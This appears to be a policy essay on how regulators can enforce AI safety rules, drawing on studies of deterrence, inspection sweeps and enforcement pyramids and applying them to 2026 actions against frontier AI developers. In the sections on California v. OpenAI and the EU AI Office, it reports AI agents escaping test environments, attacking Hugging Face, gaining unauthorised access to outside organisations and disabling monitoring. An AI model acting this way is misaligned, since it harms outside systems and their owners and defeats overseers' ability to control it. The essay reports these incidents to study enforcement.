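Many firms hear about a penalty, but some may take it more seriously than others. In *Punish One, Teach A Hundred*, D'Acunto, Weber and Xie (2019) tested this with listed Chinese companies, using cases of fraudulent loan guarantees. A company that guarantees a loan promises to repay it if the borrower does not, and insiders can abuse such promises to move money out of the company at the expense of its other shareholders.

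The researchers studied how other companies reacted after the authorities punished a state-owned company. They compared other state-owned companies in the same location with state-owned companies elsewhere and with private companies in the same location. All of them could learn about the punishment, and the companies in the same location shared a local economy. If only information mattered, the groups should have reacted in much the same way.

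The published version of *Punish One, Teach a Hundred* finds that state-owned companies close to the punished one cut their loan guarantees by more than either comparison group. The reaction was stronger where chief executives had more reason to worry about their careers or could cut guarantees at lower cost. Seeing a close peer punished seems to have made companies more cautious than the news alone would have.

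Frontier AI developers are close peers. Many are in the same city, hire from one another and sell similar products, so this result is a reason to expect that they would take seriously a case against any one of them. Their executives may respond most to a case that threatens them personally, which a fine on the company alone may not do.

A fall in loan guarantees doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in fraud, because companies can issue guarantees for legitimate reasons and frightened managers may have cut some of those too. *Punish One, Teach A Hundred* itself discusses managers' overreaction to a peer's punishment. Overreaction does little harm if it leads to fewer loan guarantees, but it could be harmful if AI developers responded to a case over a failed safety test by running fewer tests.

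| Study | Enforcer's action | Response of other firms | What they had to do to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimshack and Ward | Fines for water pollution | About 64% lower probability of violation across the state in the next year | Keep discharges below a known number |
| Johnson | Press releases about workplace-safety violations | Better compliance and fewer injuries, equal to the effect of 210 inspections | Apply mostly familiar safety measures |
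| D'Acunto and colleagues | Punishment for fraudulent loan guarantees | Larger cuts in guarantees at nearby state-owned companies | Stop issuing improper guarantees |

All three studies concern firms that could comply once they decided to. They support prosecuting an AI developer that fails to publish its safety framework or skips a test it promised to run, because its competitors know how to publish a framework and run a test. They give no reason to think a fine would help competitors work out how to measure catastrophic risk.

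### Prosecution under an unclear rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, tried prosecution in the cryptocurrency industry, which disputed what the law required. A company that offers securities to the public generally has to register the offering with the SEC and disclose its finances. Securities include shares, bonds and "investment contracts", which the Supreme Court defined in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946) as investments of money in a common enterprise with profits expected from the efforts of others. Some cryptocurrency tokens fit this definition better than others.

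The SEC warned in 2017 that tokens could be securities and then enforced the law mainly through individual cases. In December 2020 it sued Ripple Labs, which it accused of raising more than $1.3 billion from unregistered sales of a token called XRP. Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, was not a defendant, but it suspended trading in XRP the following month, long before any judgment. This was general deterrence, although Coinbase responded by withdrawing a product rather than by registering with the SEC.

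Those who favour this approach say that cases make a broad law clearer. Lawmakers cannot foresee every new product, and a court ruling on real facts gives the next firm clearer guidance than the statute's wording. An agency that doesn't yet understand a technology may also write a bad general rule. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to develop the law case by case partly for this reason. The argument suits AI well because its regulators also lack experience.

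The cryptocurrency firms objected that they had not received fair notice. Under this constitutional principle, people must be able to know what the law forbids before the government punishes them. The firms said they could not tell from *Howey* which tokens were securities, and that the SEC's registration rules, written for conventional companies and exchanges, did not suit their business. In 2022 Coinbase formally asked the SEC to write rules for digital assets. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for operating an unregistered exchange, and rejected the request for rules six months later.

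Judges mostly agreed with the SEC that firms had fair notice of the law. They rejected the fair-notice defence in cases against the token issuers Kik in 2020 and LBRY in 2022, reasoning that *Howey* had set out the test decades earlier. But a test can be clear enough to justify punishing a firm and still be too vague to plan a business around. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple had broken the law when it sold XRP directly to institutions, but not when it sold XRP to anonymous buyers on exchanges. Less than three weeks later Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same federal court, declined to follow that distinction in a case against Terraform Labs. The conflict between the two rulings would have left firms less sure which token sales were legal.

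An appeal could have settled the disagreement, but the government changed its policy first. After a new president took office in January 2025, the SEC set up a task force to develop clearer rules, and in February it dropped the Coinbase case without a penalty. It said the decision reflected its wish to reform its approach, not its view of the merits. In May it dropped its case against Binance, another large exchange. In August the SEC and Ripple abandoned their appeals, which left Torres's ruling and a $125 million penalty in place.

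Firms that had avoided American customers or withdrawn tokens had lost business by being cautious, while Coinbase had resisted and paid no fine. Other firms therefore had good reason to lower their estimate of p in the earlier calculation. A state case against an AI developer could also end without a fine if voters elected a new attorney general or Congress overrode the state's law.

The SEC's fraud cases were less open to the objection that firms lacked fair notice. In April 2024 a jury found Terraform and its founder liable for deceiving investors, which was clearly illegal without any new rule. An agency enforcing AI rules can likewise expect fewer complaints about fair notice when it accuses a developer of false statements than when it accuses one of inadequate safeguards.

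### California v. OpenAI

California's first major case over the safety of frontier AI development includes both kinds of accusation. It arose from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents left their supposedly isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

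Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, on 30 September. His office said at the time that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

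California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could behave destructively, removed protections it uses in public products, and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks and realised what had happened only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also says OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was secure and closely monitored.

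Bonta presents the incident as part of a pattern. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Using those admissions in a lawsuit may make other developers less willing to volunteer information.

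The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Attorney General Bonta says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, he had to choose the case and write the complaint without most of the internal evidence that would show whether OpenAI was unwilling or unable to control its agents. The lawsuit lets the state demand that evidence, with a judge to settle disputes over what OpenAI must produce.

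#### Claims and remedies

Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a nuisance because it endangers everyone who relies on computers connected to the internet, including those who run critical infrastructure.

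SB 53 is not one of the two statutes named in the complaint's title, and Bonta has not made a separate claim under it. It could still enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" business practice.

SB 53 only partly fits the incident. Its reporting duty mostly covers events that cause death or injury, and this one caused neither. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets, while OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, product functionality or service availability. Some of the other allegations fit better under SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, or its ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But to use those provisions, the state would have to connect the failures to harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic.

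The older laws also offer broader remedies. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the violations. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

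The total would be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who saw one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. At $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, a million violations would cost OpenAI $5 billion. Other developers cannot tell from the complaint whether the fine will be trivial or enormous. The court order may matter more to them than the fine, since it could restrict how a competitor trains and tests its next models.

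#### "Singled out"

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri added that OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry.

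The claim that the problem is wider has some support. Four days before Bonta sued, several advocacy groups brought a private suit in the same court against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several developers were investigating large numbers of incidents in which their models acted without human intervention. It lists examples involving Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. Like Bonta, the plaintiffs rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but they seek a court order against all five developers.

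Being singled out is no defence to the claims, and exemplary prosecution always singles someone out. The complaint is stronger as a point about strategy. If OpenAI's competitors have the same problem, they cannot dismiss the case as the story of one reckless firm. But punishing one firm will not solve the problem if they all have it because nobody yet knows how to control such agents reliably.

The evidence so far points to both unwillingness and inability. In a report on 26 August, OpenAI said it was moving to more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. These security measures are familiar, and OpenAI announced them quickly, which suggests it could have adopted at least some of them earlier. But according to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that models become harder to supervise as they grow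 more capable. Bonta uses these findings as evidence of danger, but they also suggest that good intentions and ordinary precautions may not be enough.

#### What other developers can learn from the case

At a press conference, Bonta summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Developers will find that principle hard to dispute but also hard to apply. An engineer planning a test needs to know how isolated the environment must be, who has to watch the agents and how quickly someone must be able to stop them. Public nuisance law doesn't specify any of this in advance, so OpenAI can object, much as the cryptocurrency firms did, that it lacked notice of what the law required.

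Bonta's likely answer is already in the complaint, which relies heavily on OpenAI's own warnings, policies and public assurances. A company that has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen one. The claim about misleading statements also gives other developers a clear reason to check that what they tell the public about testing is true. They can do that now, without any new science, but unfortunately they can also keep their statements true by promising less.

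Other firms would have learned more about the new law from a claim under SB 53. A judge might have had to decide how closely a developer must follow its framework, or when a loss of control becomes reportable. Every large developer could then have compared its framework and procedures with the ruling. A victory on nuisance or unfair competition may leave those questions open.

The remedy could make up for some of this. If the court ordered OpenAI to isolate certain tests from the internet, log every loss of control and give a named person the power to stop an experiment, other developers could copy these measures even though the order would not bind them. A published settlement with the same terms would be useful sooner. If the settlement required only a payment, other developers would learn only what the incident had cost OpenAI.

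## Do broad sweeps raise compliance across an industry?

A developer has little reason to complain of being singled out when most of its competitors face the same questions at about the same time. It also has less reason to fear losing customers to a less careful rival. But the enforcer can't examine each company in as much depth, because staff who could spend a year on one company's internal documents have to spread that year across the industry.

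In a sweep, some enforcers inspect sites, some send firms a written demand for information, and some impose roughly the same penalty on every firm that committed the same common violation. Researchers know most about inspections, because regulators have sometimes chosen the sites at random.

### Random inspections in California

Inspectors usually visit the workplaces they worry about most, which makes the effect of a visit hard to measure. A factory that has just had many accidents often has fewer the next year, whether or not anyone inspects it. Choosing workplaces by lottery removes this problem because the chosen workplaces differ from the others only by chance.

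California's workplace-safety agency chose some of its inspections at random from lists of workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not. The paper counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs, because an inspection can prompt an employer to keep a fuller log. That makes the workplace look more dangerous even as it becomes safer.

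The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their injury costs were 26% lower. Levine and colleagues estimate the saving at about $355,000 per employer over five years. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or went out of business more often, although a sample of this size could miss a small loss. The result is impressive given that early federal inspectors had become notorious for citing trivial violations.

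The study measured how an inspection affects the workplace that receives it. If the comparison workplaces also became more careful after hearing about the inspections, the true effect is larger than 9.4%. A sweep of the whole industry would give every workplace the benefit of a visit if the agency could afford the visits and inspectors remained as thorough throughout the sweep as they were at the start.

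### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a much more disappointing result. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator and 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but compliance rose only slightly and average pollution barely fell.

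The researchers argue that the lottery sent inspectors to the wrong places. Suppose 10 out of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can afford 20 inspections. A lottery will reach two of the ten on average. If inspectors choose the plants themselves, and local knowledge leads them to an extreme polluter on half of their visits, they can reach all ten. That knowledge might come from earlier visits, neighbours' complaints or familiarity with a type of factory.

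Missing the extreme polluters mattered because only they faced the regulator's most serious measures, such as plant closure. An inspection that found a plant slightly over the limit usually led to little more than a warning. Plant managers who understood this had no strong reason to spend money on cleaner production just because inspectors came more often.

Duflo and colleagues built a model of how the regulator chose its targets. Left to itself, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The model implies that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, because inspectors in the experiment could not freely choose where to make the extra inspections. In Gujarat, the value of inspectors' knowledge seems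 to have outweighed the familiar risk that they would use such freedom to favour friends or collect bribes.

### Why the results differ

The California study compared a random inspection with no inspection, while the Gujarat study added random inspections to a system in which regulators already watched the worst plants closely. Inspectors can learn a lot from a first visit to a place they rarely see, but much less from a second or third visit to an average plant.

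The costs and benefits of complying also differed. A Californian inspector who found a missing machine guard could order the employer to fit one, which would also save the employer money on injury claims. A Gujarati plant had to keep paying to run its treatment equipment, and most of the benefit went to the people living nearby.

AI developers partly resemble both groups. Few officials have ever inspected them, so a first inspection should reveal a great deal, as in California. But outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so developers have less reason of their own to fix what an inspector finds. If a sweep ends in letters and no further action, AI developers could respond about as little as the plants in Gujarat did.

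### How much better targeting could achieve

Johnson, Levine and Toffel followed their Californian study with *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), which used federal data to estimate how many more injuries inspectors could prevent by choosing workplaces better. Under the programme they studied, OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates and assigned some inspections among them at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction, very close to the Californian figure.

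The researchers then used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. OSHA could have averted more than twice as many injuries by making the same number of inspections at those workplaces. It could have achieved much of that gain without machine learning by using several years of injury counts to choose workplaces. OSHA had relied on a single earlier year of injury rates, which go up and down by chance.

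OSHA could do this only because it had records from tens of thousands of workplaces. An AI enforcer has a few dozen publicly known incidents, and the companies that have disclosed the most may simply be the most honest. A first sweep can collect the information the enforcer needs for later targeting.

A regulator with thousands of factories can't inspect most of them, whereas one with ten large developers can question all ten but still has to choose which model, tests and weeks of records to examine at each. Random checks within a company would be wasteful for the same reason as in Gujarat, unless staff have no idea where the problems are.

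### One violation, one price

Securities firms in the United States must keep copies of their staff's business messages, usually for three years, so that regulators can review them. By the late 2010s many bankers were discussing business on their own phones, using texts and apps such as WhatsApp that their employers did not approve or record. In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million for failing to keep these messages. The SEC then asked other firms to search their employees' phones.

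In September 2022 the SEC settled with 16 firms at once for a total of $1.1 billion. Eight large banking groups, including Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Barclays, paid $125 million each. Jefferies and Nomura paid $50 million each, and Cantor Fitzgerald paid $10 million. Further rounds followed, and by late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties. The US derivatives regulator collected more than $1 billion in parallel cases.

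The firms admitted the facts, and most had to hire outside consultants to review their rules about personal phones. Many banks issued company phones or installed software that records messages, and asked staff to certify regularly that they were following the rules. Some punished employees. The Financial Times reported that Morgan Stanley docked the pay of individual bankers, in some cases by more than $1 million.

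A single prosecution would have worked badly here because nearly every firm was breaking the rule. JPMorgan could have asked why it alone should pay, and its competitors could have waited to see whether the SEC was serious. Once the SEC had imposed the same penalty on eight groups, every other firm could estimate its own. Firms could also buy the remedy from a software company. There is no good measurement of how far private messaging fell. The new phones, software and certificates show that firms built the capacity to comply, but some bankers may still be texting clients.

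Many in the industry objected that the SEC was punishing bad record-keeping rather than harm. In most of the settlements, the SEC did not accuse anyone of using the missing messages to cheat an investor. In 2024, SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda also questioned whether even a diligent firm could satisfy the agency, since no employer can see every message on an employee's phone.

The SEC answered that missing messages had obstructed its investigations. This is a strong argument, because an investigator can't look for fraud in messages that nobody kept. It justifies requiring the records and penalising firms that lack them, but it does not show that $125 million was the right amount. A penalty far above the harm can also lead firms to spend their compliance budgets on whatever the regulator measures.

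An AI enforcer could use the same method for duties that are clear and widely neglected. Under the AI Act, for example, the AI Office could seek to fine every provider that failed to publish a summary of its training data the same small percentage of turnover. Some regulators also offer lower penalties in a sweep to firms that report their own violations. A standard fine makes little sense for inadequate safeguards, because two developers that failed to run the same test may pose very different risks.

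### Changing behaviour by asking questions

A written demand costs much less than an inspection, and it can change a company's behaviour before the regulator has proved anything. In March 2024 the European Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask LinkedIn whether advertisers could target its users through sensitive personal data. By June, LinkedIn had stopped letting advertisers target people in the EU by their LinkedIn groups.

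That same March the Commission asked eight large online services, including YouTube, TikTok and Microsoft's search engine Bing, identical questions about how they were managing the risks of generative AI. Microsoft did not hand over all the internal documents and data the Commission wanted. The Commission had thus found a company that needed closer attention, and in May it sent Microsoft a binding demand with a deadline and the threat of a fine.

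Public questions to one firm can also influence others. The SEC reviews companies' annual reports and publishes its comments. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) studied companies that had received no comments on their descriptions of business risks. These companies changed their descriptions more if the SEC had commented on the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. But the study measured what companies wrote about risk, and a company can describe a danger better without reducing it.

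### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI providers, describes the office's approach before the requests as very cooperative. In the requests, the office assumed that providers had used that earlier period to work out which rules applied to them, draft their documentation, appoint a representative and either sign the Code of Practice or find another way to comply.

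The news became widely known on 1 September, when Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the EU was questioning dozens of companies. The Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson described two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency.

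The copyright and safety requests reached different numbers of companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, for which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave an interview, applies the figure of more than 30 only to the copyright requests. The safety requests went to an unspecified number of developers, including some of the most advanced. They asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it.

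The August requests were only partly a sweep, because the AI Office did not write to everyone. Euractiv reports that the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required form on their training data or had not answered informal questions. This targeting is sensible and takes almost no effort, because anyone can see whether a form is missing. It also applies the lesson from Gujarat, where inspectors achieved most when they could follow such signals.

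The selection for the safety requests is harder to defend. Virkkunen said the Commission left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. That rewards cooperation and saves work, but the office may end up with formal, comparable answers from secondary companies and only informal ones from the leaders. Informal talks, even weekly ones, may not reveal a company's serious problems.

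### From a broad round to two companies

OpenAI and Anthropic were in contact with the AI Office, and both had disclosed serious incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed in October that both companies and several Chinese firms had received binding demands.

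The AI Office then asked more specific questions, drawing on its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment, safety and security. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

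By early December the Commission was assessing the replies. It was also preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Moving from general questions to detailed ones is a good use of a small staff, but the detailed round may cover too few companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's statement in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The Commission's account of the containment questions mentions only OpenAI and Anthropic. If officials ask only those two for a full list of breaches, they cannot tell whether the two have unusually weak safeguards or have only been more open. Sending the same questions to Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral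 would take a few more letters and let officials compare the companies.

A legal dispute could also limit what the AI Office does with the answers. The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treats the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. According to people cited in Bloomberg's report, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such a failure.

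Information requests have an advantage over prosecution because they can proceed while this dispute is unresolved. A company that refused to answer would risk a fine if its reading of the exemption were wrong. However, Euractiv explains that if a company ignores a first request, the Commission can issue another, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

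The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, also narrowed its focus from many companies to two. SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that at the end of September the agency confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. Two weeks later it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas seek documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to an Axios account cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation had begun that summer.

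The FTC has no AI safety statute to enforce. It relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of that ban. Its main strength is its power to compare a company's public statements with its own documents, so its investigation is more useful for catching false assurances than for deciding how safe a model should be.

The agency has a separate power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. That was closer to a true sweep, because the companies received similar questions at the same time. Companies may answer such a study more openly than an investigative subpoena that could lead to a lawsuit, although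 the FTC can use what it learns from a study to start one.

### What regulators learn from the answers

A regulator that asks ten developers the same question can see how much their practices vary and whether any company's is unusual, which it can learn little about from a single reply. If eight developers keep complete records of what their agents do during tests and two do not, the two will struggle to argue that it is impossible. The regulator can also turn the best answers into guidance for the other developers, which matters for duties as vague as the one to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk.

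The regulator can also learn from the replies which questions no developer can answer. If all ten developers give different and poorly supported estimates of the chance that a model will escape, the problem is probably that nobody has a good method for estimating it. If one developer has a good estimate and the others never tried to make one, the problem is closer to unwillingness.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on companies to describe themselves. Several civil-society groups argue in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the strictest duties in the AI Act rest on such self-declarations and that the EU must be able to verify them. Hiring outside auditors is not enough by itself. In another experiment in Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the plants had often reported false pollution readings.

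Regulators can check some answers against information they already have. OpenAI, for example, reportedly admitted to Californian investigators that there had been more than 80 losses of control. If its reply to the AI Office listed only 30 breaches, officials could ask why the numbers differed. The company might have a good explanation, such as a different definition of a breach. If it did not, the AI Office could seek a fine for the misleading reply alone.

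Regulators also need enough staff to read the replies to a sweep. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each of 30 replies took two people two weeks to read, the full set would take 120 weeks of staff time, or more than three weeks for the whole unit. Other parts of the AI Office can share the work, but a sweep with 200 questions would soon produce more material than the staff could use. The office would learn more from ten questions that every company must answer with evidence.

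### What developers must build to answer

An honest reply can require a company to create things it lacks. To answer the request for every case in which a model breached containment, the developer first has to decide what counts as a breach. It then needs stored records of what its agents did, software or staff to search them, and someone with the authority to obtain records from every research team. A company that deletes those records after a week cannot answer the question.

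The table sets out what some of the AI Office's questions demand of a developer.

| Question | What the developer needs in order to answer | Possible meaning of a poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did models breach containment? | A definition of a breach, stored records of agents' actions and a way to search them | The company learns of incidents mainly from outsiders |
| Was anyone in the EU affected? | A list of outside systems that the agents reached, and contact with their owners | The company stopped investigating once its own systems were safe |
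| What did you change afterwards? | Dated versions of the risk assessment and a record of who approved each change | Staff wrote the justification after the request arrived |
| What access do outside evaluators get, and what happens to their advice? | Access records and a response to each recommendation | Evaluators arrive too late or see too little to affect a release |
| How do you monitor models in public use? | Working monitoring tools and figures on alerts and responses | The company has a policy but has not put it into practice |

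Questions like these can help developers build the capacity to comply even when the regulator does not yet know what adequate safety looks like, because any standard that might later apply would require them to know what their agents did.

Whether a sweep raises compliance depends largely on how the regulator words its requests. A company's legal department can answer "Describe your process for investigating incidents" with a polished memo, but the company can only answer "Send the records of your last five incidents, with the time at which each person learned of them" if the process exists. The SEC's messaging sweep was hard to satisfy with a memo because its staff wanted the messages themselves. Cornelißen quotes the Commission's spokesperson making a related point, that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a provider plans to take.

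Even a demanding request may build capacity only briefly. A developer can pay a law firm to reconstruct six months of events, send the reply and return to its old habits. If it expects the same questions every year, keeping records as it goes will usually be cheaper, and safety staff who want those records can point to the deadline when someone asks them to wait.

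## Does cooperation first and punishment later work?

Under cooperative escalation, a regulator that gets a poor answer to an information request first helps the firm supply what is missing and turns to penalties only if the firm does not respond. Regulators like this approach because it costs less than litigation and keeps firms talking to them. But it depends on firms believing that they will be punished if they stop cooperating.

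### Why a firm would cooperate

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes enforcement as a repeated game. The firm can comply with the purpose of a rule or evade it. The regulator can be flexible, overlooking trivial breaches and giving advice, or strict, penalising every breach it finds. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the firm's payoff first and higher numbers better.

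| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm evades | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the firm complies and the regulator is flexible, both do well because the firm spends its money on safety rather than lawyers and the regulator gets compliance cheaply. The firm does even better if it evades a flexible regulator. A strict regulator can demand extra paperwork from a compliant firm, so the firm gets nothing in that case. If the firm evades and the regulator is strict, they fight and both do badly.

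If the two meet only once, each gains a point by being uncooperative, whatever the other does. They end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

Repeated dealings change the calculation. Let w be the weight the firm gives to the next round compared with this one, which is lower if the firm is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. A firm that always complies with a flexible regulator earns 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, or 3/(1 − w) in total. A firm that starts evading earns 4 once, and then 1 in every later round because the regulator has become strict. Complying pays better if

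3/(1 − w) > 4 + w/(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 1/3. The threshold is the same if the regulator forgives the firm as soon as it complies again, a strategy known as tit for tat. Forgiveness matters in practice because some violations are mistakes, and a regulator that never forgave one would end up fighting every firm.

So far the regulator has noticed every violation. If it instead notices evasion with probability q in each round and stays flexible until it does, the firm complies only if q is at least (1 − w)/2w. A 6% chance of discovery is enough for a firm that weights the next round at w = 0.9, but the chance has to be 50% for one that weights it at 0.5. Long relationships can therefore make up for weak monitoring, which helps an AI regulator that will deal with the same few developers for years. A state attorney general who may lose the power to sue if Congress overrides the state's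 law has less leverage over them.

### The top of the pyramid

The firm cooperates only because strict enforcement would leave it worse off. If penalties are so light that evading a strict regulator earns the firm 2 instead of 1, w has to exceed 1/2 for the firm to cooperate. If evading earns it 3 or more, no value of w is high enough, and the firm evades from the start. SB 53 comes close to this last case when a delayed release would cost a large developer more than the maximum penalty.

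The regulator must also be willing to carry out its threat. In the table, it gains a point by being strict with an evasive firm. If a long case would take up too much of its staff's time or provoke a political backlash, its payoff from being strict could fall below zero. A firm that knows this can ignore the threat, however large the fine is on paper.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned Scholz's game into a practical scheme in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which introduced the enforcement pyramid. Their example runs from persuasion through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to the suspension and then the loss of a firm's licence. They argued that regulators with a severe sanction at the top can settle most problems at the bottom, because firms know that penalties will escalate if they refuse to cooperate. The middle levels matter because a regulator that can only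 write letters or close a factory will rarely close one over a moderate violation, and firms will soon realise that they face nothing worse than letters.

The pyramid also lets a regulator deal with unwilling and incapable firms without having to guess which is which. The regulator first gives advice. A firm that lacked knowledge uses it, while a firm that was calculating its profits carries on until penalties make compliance more profitable. If a firm cannot comply even after advice and penalties, the regulator can stop the dangerous activity.

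Sorting firms this way takes time, which is tolerable when each violation does limited harm but much less so when a single failure could be catastrophic. Braithwaite has therefore treated starting with persuasion as a presumption that a serious danger can override. Cooperation is also risky because officials who meet the same managers every month may come to share the managers' view of the industry, a criticism often made of bank supervision before 2008. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups access to the same information as the regulator, so that outsiders could object to a lenient deal.

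### Concentrating penalties on firms with bad records

The economist Winston Harrington wanted to explain why most American firms seemed to comply with environmental rules most of the time, even though inspectors visited rarely and fined few of the violators they found. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), he showed that a regulator can get more compliance from the same limited penalties by treating firms according to their compliance records.

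Suppose an agency oversees 100 firms and can make 20 inspections a year. The largest fine is $1 million, and complying costs each firm $300,000 a year. If the agency inspects at random, a violating firm expects to pay $200,000 a year in fines, so no firm complies.

Now suppose the agency divides the firms into two groups. Each firm in good standing has a 10% chance of being inspected, and if the agency finds a violation, it moves the firm to a target group without a fine. Each target firm has a 40% chance of being inspected and pays the full fine for any violation. A violator in the target group therefore expects a fine of $400,000, so target firms comply. The agency returns half of the target firms it finds complying to good standing. Over time, about a third of the firms will be in the target group, and the agency will still make 20 inspections. Compliance will have risen from zero to one-third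 without any new money or powers.

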